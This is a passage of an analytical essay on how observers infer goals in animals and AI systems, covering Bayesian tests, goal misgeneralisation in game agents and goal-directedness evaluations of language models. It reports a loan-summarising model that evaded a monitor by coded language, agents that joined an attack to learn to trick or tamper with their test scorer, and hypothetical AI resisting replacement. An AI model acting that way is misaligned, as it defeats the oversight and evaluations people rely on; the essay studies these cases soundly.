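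The objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to stop its hunger, or only the cheese's protein. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Experimenters can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for another food or by feeding the mouse first. But however many tests they run, finer distinctions will remain.

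Biologists face the same difficulty with reproduction. Hamilton had to count grandchildren instead of offspring to predict sex ratios, and a sterile worker's behaviour makes sense only if its relatives' offspring count too. These versions of the goal lead to different predictions in some cases, so biologists could choose between them. Skalse and colleagues point out that the choice makes no practical difference when two versions lead to the same prediction in every case anyone cares about.

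Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measures assume a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it strategically. They imagine two mice that can both smell the cheese and watch each other. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

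This is a limit for complicated cases, but some interactions are simple enough to solve. Hamilton solved one, between wasp mothers sharing a patch, and biologists could test the sex ratios he predicted without working out what any wasp thought about the others.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe how well a formal model fits a system, and don't reveal an underlying property of the system. They propose studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many interacting agents. They are right that the result depends on the outcomes and alternatives the observer chooses. But observers who agree on these will all get 0.19 for the mouse. Speed also has to be measured relative to something, yet it isn't a matter of opinion. Their objection shows that "how goal-directed is this animal?" is an incomplete question until someone specifies the goal and the basis for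 comparison.

### Sugar and offspring

Suppose an animal's ancestors lived where sweet food was nearly always good for them. One observer thinks that the animal seeks sugar, and another thinks that it seeks offspring. Bayes' rule tells them how to revise the odds after each observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | seeks sugar) / P(observation | seeks offspring)

Observers start with even odds between two hypotheses, that an animal's goal is sugar and that its goal is offspring. They watch it choose between ripe and unripe fruit in its ancestral surroundings. Ripe fruit is both sweeter and more nourishing, so each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal choosing it. Each time it does, the odds are multiplied by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so they are still even after a hundred such choices. Those choices favour either hypothesis over random choice by more than 10²⁷ to 1,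 but even a million more could not show whether the goal is sugar or offspring.

The observers then offer the animal a new choice between a very sweet food that causes infertility and a bland one that doesn't. If the animal seeks sugar, it will take the sweet food with probability 0.9. If it seeks offspring and knows what the food does, it will take it with probability 0.1. It takes the sweet food, and the odds become 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, in favour of sugar. This choice is more informative than the previous hundred because it is the first for which the hypotheses make different predictions. An observer who initially thought the animal was nine times as likely to seek offspring as sugar would now consider the two equally likely.

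The figure of 0.1 applies only if the animal knows that the sweet food causes infertility. An animal that seeks offspring but doesn't know this would take the food as readily as one that seeks sugar, so both probabilities would be 0.9 and the odds would stay even. If the observers think there is a 50% chance that the animal knows, the probability that an offspring-seeker takes the food is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5. The odds then move only to 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1.

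Tyler suggests that organisms expect the world to be like the one their ancestors lived in. This has the same effect, because an organism that seeks offspring and always expects sweet food to be nourishing will make the same choices as one that seeks sugar.

A good test therefore has to let the animal learn the consequences first, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats. People are easier to test, because someone can tell them what a food or a pill does.

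## The goals of trained AI systems

Engineers choose what to score an AI system on during training, so its goal might seem easier to find than an animal's. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024), an essay about large language models (the systems behind chatbots), proposes that such a model's goal is to model text, "akin to how the goal of humans is reproduction". Others say an AI system's goal is reward, or a low training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Like Tyler's claim, these treat what a process favoured as the goal of whatever the process produced.

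### Training and selection, part by part

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to improve the outputs. In supervised learning, the training data include the right answer for every input. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After each training picture, a program compares AlexNet's output with the correct category and shifts the weights slightly to make that category more probable. Engineers start training a language model in nearly the same way, by having it predict the next word of existing texts. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.2, its loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. A change that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers the loss to 1.39.

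In reinforcement learning, the system gets rewards but nobody tells it the right answer. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, takes in the picture on the screen, chooses a move and receives points. A move that earns nothing now may be necessary for earning points later, so DQN estimates the total reward that will follow each move. It corrects each estimate in the direction of

reward + γ × (best estimate in the next situation) − (old estimate)

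where γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a player in the first room can either take 1 point and end the game or walk on to a second room, where opening a chest earns 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, and the program applies each correction in full. The first time it opens the chest, its estimate for opening the chest rises to 10. The next time it walks into the second room, its estimate for walking on rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. That is more than 1, so from then on it ignores the single point.

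Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022) matches the parts of learning with the parts of natural selection. The table follows this comparison and adds a row on whether the system has access to its own score.

| | Natural selection | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Inherited traits in a population | The weights of one network over time | The weights or estimates of one system over time |
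| What earns the score | A whole life | A single answer | A series of actions |
| What the score measures | Offspring | Closeness to the right answer | Total reward |
| What survives | Traits whose bearers leave more offspring | Weights that bring answers closer to the right ones | Weights or estimates that lead to more reward |
| Access to the score | None | The training program has it, but the network normally doesn't take it as an input | The learning algorithm has it, but the network that picks the actions often doesn't |

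All three processes keep features because of their effects, so Butlin thinks all three give rise to functions, but he thinks only reinforcement learning gives a system goals. AlexNet's label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so AlexNet can't learn to give one answer for the sake of a later one. The game player, by contrast, walks past the single point for the sake of the chest. By this criterion, a language model trained only to predict text has a function but no goals. It could gain goals if engineers then train it by reinforcement learning on whole answers, because its early words affect what it can write next.

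Butlin doesn't test the idea on animals, but it seems to count against Tyler's view. An animal's brain, not natural selection, stores information about which actions lead to which results, as the animal learns what brings food or pain. The goals produced by this learning would be getting food and avoiding pain, while reproduction would be what the whole system is for.

Butlin accepts an odd consequence of this account. An engineer who knew what DQN does in every situation could use supervised learning to train a second network to make exactly the same moves. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play, but Butlin would say that only DQN has goals, because of how each came to make its moves. A goal in this sense is close to a function, and Butlin says that the account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

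### Is reward the goal?

Some systems do represent reward and choose their actions to get it. R-Max, another of Butlin's examples, keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward each situation brings. It chooses actions by adding up the rewards several steps ahead. If an engineer changed an entry in the reward table, R-Max would change its plans at once, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did when the pellets had made them ill, so it is close to literally true that R-Max's goal is reward.

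It is less true of DQN. If a game stopped giving points for opening chests and DQN could no longer learn, its estimates would stay the same and it would go on opening chests, like the rats that had practised for too long. Many reinforcement learning methods don't require the network that picks the actions to estimate reward, and use reward only to determine how the training program changes the weights. *Making the “stance” explicit*, an essay on LessWrong, summarises an argument by the AI researcher Alex Turner that people talk carelessly when they say such systems have the goal of obtaining reward. A given system could have that goal, but we can't infer this just because training favoured behaviour that earned reward.

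The parallel with reproduction therefore holds only in part, and it fails in at least two ways. First, no animal other than a human has a concept of inclusive fitness, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about how engineers train language models, and could in principle work out what they are scoring and aim at that. Second, engineers can look at what their system does and change the score, whereas nobody adjusted the selection pressures that shaped the jewel beetle.

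### What evolution shows about training

Nate Soares, who argued that humans aren't fitness maximisers, was mainly interested in what this implies about AI. Natural selection selected our ancestors for inclusive fitness for hundreds of millions of years, yet humans invented contraception. If so much selection for one thing produced creatures that want other things, engineers who train a powerful AI system on some score shouldn't expect its goal to be a high score, or whatever they meant the score to measure.

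Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this compares the wrong processes. Natural selection shapes brains only through genes, which set up a brain and some crude rewards such as sweetness and pain. The brain then learns on its own for decades. On this view, training an AI system is like the learning that happens within one life, and people tend to end up wanting the things that rewarded them. Pope also rejected the usual lesson of the ice cream example, because no individual learned in the Pleistocene and then moved to a modern city. People who grow up now like ice cream because they have eaten it and enjoyed it.

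A 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman helps show what each side has right. Each simulated creature had two networks. One chose its movements and could learn. The other, fixed for life by the creature's genes, rated how good its situation was. The world contained food, obstacles and carnivores, but provided no rewards. A creature whose genes made it rate carnivores highly would get better at approaching them until one ate it. Selection on the rating network and learning in the movement network are both "training", but they act on different things and at very different speeds.

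Pope is right that gradient-based training of a network resembles the second process more than the first. It also uses far more information. A beetle's life yields one number, its count of offspring, while each word of a training text is used to adjust billions of weights. Evolution's poor record at giving animals the goal of reproduction is therefore weak evidence that engineers will fail as badly, though this doesn't show that they will succeed. A creature in the simulation learns to pursue what its judging network rewards, and someone still has to make sure that the network rewards the right things. Even when it does, a system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. Researchers have observed this directly, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on an analogy with evolution.

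### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues published in 2022. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and only touching it earned a reward. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

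The reward was correct, and the agents remained competent. In the training levels, seeking coins and seeking the end of the level led to the same behaviour, just as seeking sugar and seeking offspring did when the only choice was between ripe and unripe fruit. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often.

Langosco and colleagues counted a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the behaviour fitted an agent better than a device, in the sense of Orseau and colleagues' comparison. This condition addresses the possible objection that "run to the right" is a habit rather than a goal. Their second game gives stronger evidence of a goal. Agents learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right-hand corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents found their way through unfamiliar mazes to the empty corner,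 which takes more than a habit of turning right.

A third game is the closest to the biological examples. Agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were many chests and few keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for, much as people still seek out sugar because eating it once helped their ancestors have children.

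Researchers at DeepMind, led by Rohin Shah, published further cases the same year. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do it by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it kept losing points.

These systems are old and very small, but the problem doesn't depend on their size. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explained why ordinary training can fail to correct it. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end still gets 99.9% of the available reward, so training for a high average reward does little to change its behaviour. They studied training that instead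 minimises the agent's worst shortfall on any level. By that standard, the agent fails completely, because it gets no reward on the one odd level. They proved that misgeneralisation remains possible when training comes close to the best possible average, but not when it comes close to the smallest possible worst shortfall. In grid-world experiments, existing methods based on this idea resisted the problem better, though they didn't always find the right policy.

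That remedy still requires a person or a program to come up with the odd levels. The designers of a game can list all or most of what went along with the coin, but nobody can make such a list for a language model that has learned from a large part of the internet.

### Able but unwilling

People give language models goals in plain words, so one can at least ask how hard a model tries to achieve the goal it was given. The trouble is that a model may fail because it doesn't try or because it isn't able, and measures based on success alone mix the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated them by first measuring what each model could do:

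goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It could measure each block any number of times, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. Averaging reduces the error for an 8 cm block from about 0.8 cm after one measurement to about 0.2 cm after sixteen.

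Two blocks chosen at random from four make a tower 15 cm tall on average, and the best two make one 17 cm tall. If a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but reaches only 16.2 cm, it has gained 1.2 cm over the random average out of the 1.8 cm it could have gained, so its score is 0.67. A model that measures less well and could reach only 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that height, although its tower is shorter.

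To find out what a model could do, the researchers asked it in a separate test only to measure a block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that looked tallest. They did the same for three harder tasks. In one, the model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build them, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with excerpts from Wikipedia. The last combined all of this with the unreliable measurements.

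Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three of Google's Gemini models, three of OpenAI's GPT models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several models made full use of their abilities when they only had to plan, but most didn't when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, and the results don't rule out a full score for either. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without taking more. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement.

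Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. They also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model and not just the task.

All three companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The method is still useful, but it can mistake inability for unwillingness, because a model might have each skill and be unable to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, which makes this explanation less likely. They also note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may then be pursuing brevity, as an animal saves energy. A low score therefore shows that the model wasn't fully pursuing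 the goal of building the tower, but doesn't show what else it was pursuing.

### Two unknowns at once

Anyone who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often guess the third. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's desires in most situations, so an observer can work out what the animal believes from what it does. Nobody has a similar list of desires for language models. Smith and colleagues consider "reduce training loss" but set it aside because, like inclusive fitness for animals, it is so abstract that the system is unlikely to think about it.

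A model's beliefs are also hard to identify. They change with the wording of the prompt, and a model given a description of a situation may respond by role-playing. If it then makes a false statement, it may be trying to mislead someone or playing a character, or the prompt may have changed its beliefs. Experiments on animals don't usually have this problem.

One case that Smith and colleagues discuss is a model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model ended up describing applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues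 think a habit is more likely in such a narrow setting, but say that only further investigation could tell.

They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. Perhaps the dog wants its owner to believe something false, or perhaps it has only learned that whining opens doors. If it kept whining at an obviously sceptical owner, the second explanation would probably be right. One can test a language model in the same way, by changing what it has reason to believe and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Such a test is much easier to repeat a thousand times with a model than with a dog, but every change to the prompt may also change the role the model is playing.

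The contrast with animals is slightly overstated, since biologists can argue at length about what a particular bird wants, as they have over the plover's broken-wing display and the jay's hidden worms. But they are choosing from a short list of likely desires. Without such a list, an observer faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in full, because almost any goal can fit the behaviour.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which provides a kind of evidence about their goals that animals can't give. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the co-investigator Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how their test's automatic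 scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. This goal was also about a score, but it was the score on their current test, which is not necessarily what their training had rewarded. Smith and colleagues regard written reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence, because it doesn't always match what produced the behaviour, and future systems may not put their plans into words.

### Whether usefulness justifies attribution

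Dennett would say that a language model is an agent if treating it as one predicts what it will do, because that is all there is to being an agent. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. On his view, if an observer can explain a system well by attributing beliefs and goals to it, and especially if no other explanation will do, this is good evidence that the system really has them, but it isn't what having them consists in. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much.

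List also answers the objection that an AI system is only an algorithm. At one level of description, a person is only a collection of cells, but nobody could explain an election by describing cells. Likewise, if the best explanation of an AI system's behavior involves its goals, that explanation isn't false just because the system can also be described in terms of weights and sums.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept that saying a chess program "wants" to protect its queen is often practical, but hold that this implies nothing about what the program is really like. They argue that claims about an AI system's intentions need separate evidence, and they find no strong evidence of intentions in current systems. They also caution against trusting the impression that a chatbot has a mind,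 since people in the 1960s credited ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple chatbot, with understanding and empathy. A better chatbot might only strengthen the same mistaken impression.

List's argument doesn't rest on impressions, which ELIZA gives good reason to distrust. ELIZA fails List's test because treating it as an understanding listener predicts its next reply badly, while a short list of its rules predicts it perfectly. But List moves rather quickly from "useful" to "necessary". A commenter on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* noticed that people say both thermostats and friends "want" things, yet expect quite different behaviour from each. Knowing that a system "wants" something helps little in predicting its behaviour until one has learned what that kind of system does, and much of the accuracy may then come from that knowledge.

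There is separate support of the kind that Freire and colleagues ask for, but it mostly concerns beliefs. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered this record, its moves changed. This does for an Othello board what the king-and-pawn table did for Deep Blue's endings. But the training gave the model no reason to win, so it had something like beliefs about the game without a player's goal of winning. *Making the “stance” explicit* similarly finds that, for models that have only learned to predict text, it helps a lot to think of them as having beliefs but hardly at all to think of them as having goals.

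The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested the more modest terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire if its behaviour supports interpreting it as having a belief or desire, whether or not it has a mind. A quasi-desire is close to an organism's as-if goal. Engineers can use these terms to make predictions without settling whether the system has a mind, but the terms don't help them decide which quasi-desire to attribute.

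### Programs that copy themselves

Reproduction is an odd candidate for the goal of most AI systems. The training program changes a network's weights and carries on with the same network, which doesn't have offspring when its loss falls. However, Tyler's description fits some artificial systems better than it fits most animals.

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds short programs that copy themselves. Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions. The program finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free stretch of memory, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs too. Random changes and copying errors produce variants, and when the memory fills up, a routine Ray called the reaper deletes programs, generally the oldest first. Ray didn't set any task or score. A type of program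 became common if it was copied faster than it was deleted.

Someone who assumes that these programs are trying to make as many copies of themselves as possible can predict a lot about them. For example, programs should become shorter if each gets the same amount of processor time, because a program half as long can copy itself about twice as often. They did become shorter, and some eventually copied themselves with only 22 instructions. Ray also found parasites of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's code instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to them.

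This is still only an as-if goal. A Tierran program keeps a record of its own length, but nothing in it represents having many descendants, and if something blocked its usual way of copying, it would not look for another. The description fits so well because copying is nearly all that such a program does, and copying produces a descendant directly. A bird spends its day feeding, hiding and singing, so an observer has to trace a long chain of causes from its behaviour to its descendants.

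### Is self-perpetuation the only real goal?

Many AI safety researchers expect that a capable AI system with almost any goal would try to preserve itself as a means to that goal, since it can't pursue the goal once it has been switched off. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jamie Freestone argues instead that if anything counts as a goal, in AI systems as in bacteria, it is self-perpetuation. Freestone reasons that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, so a system is unlikely to last unless its other apparent aims help it continue.

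Freestone admits that the central claim is tautological but thinks it is hard to deny. It is hard to deny, but the tautology is a flaw because "things that last tend to last" is as true of granite as of bacteria and can't be used to predict what either will do. It also doesn't follow that existing is a system's goal just because the system must exist in order to do something. A driver needs petrol to reach the coast, but petrol isn't the purpose of the trip.

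Deep Blue is a clear counterexample, because its own future did not affect how it scored positions. It pursued checkmate until it won the 1997 match, and then IBM retired it. The male *Antechinus*, which mates until its body fails, raises a different difficulty. Freestone could answer that the animal perpetuates its genes, but then "self-perpetuation" means survival in one case and copying in another, and survival and copying can require opposite behaviour.

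Freestone's own examples support the same conclusion. Predators can eat so much of their prey that their own numbers collapse, and a parasite can be so virulent that it dies out with its host. An AI system might likewise put all its resources into a doomed project, destroy humanity, and then stop working because nobody was left to run the power stations. Freestone offers these examples as reasons to keep worrying, but a system that destroys itself in pursuit of something else can't have had self-perpetuation as its only goal.

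The argument would work for AI systems that varied, copied themselves, and lasted or vanished depending on how well they did so, as in Tierra. Most AI systems today persist because people find them useful. People keep a spam filter, for example, because it catches spam. Companies run more copies of models that customers like, so there is some selection for being copied, but it favours models that please customers. Similarly, growers propagate seedless bananas from cuttings because customers like them, and these bananas have become very common while losing the ability to make seeds.

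One could test whether a particular AI system values its survival as an end in itself. Suppose an AI agent manages someone's schedule and learns that a better program is ready to take over. If the agent protects itself only to manage the schedule, it should let the other program replace it. If its real goal is to perpetuate itself, it would resist, even though the schedule would suffer. Asking the agent what it wants would be a poor test, because language models readily play the part of a machine that is afraid of being switched off.
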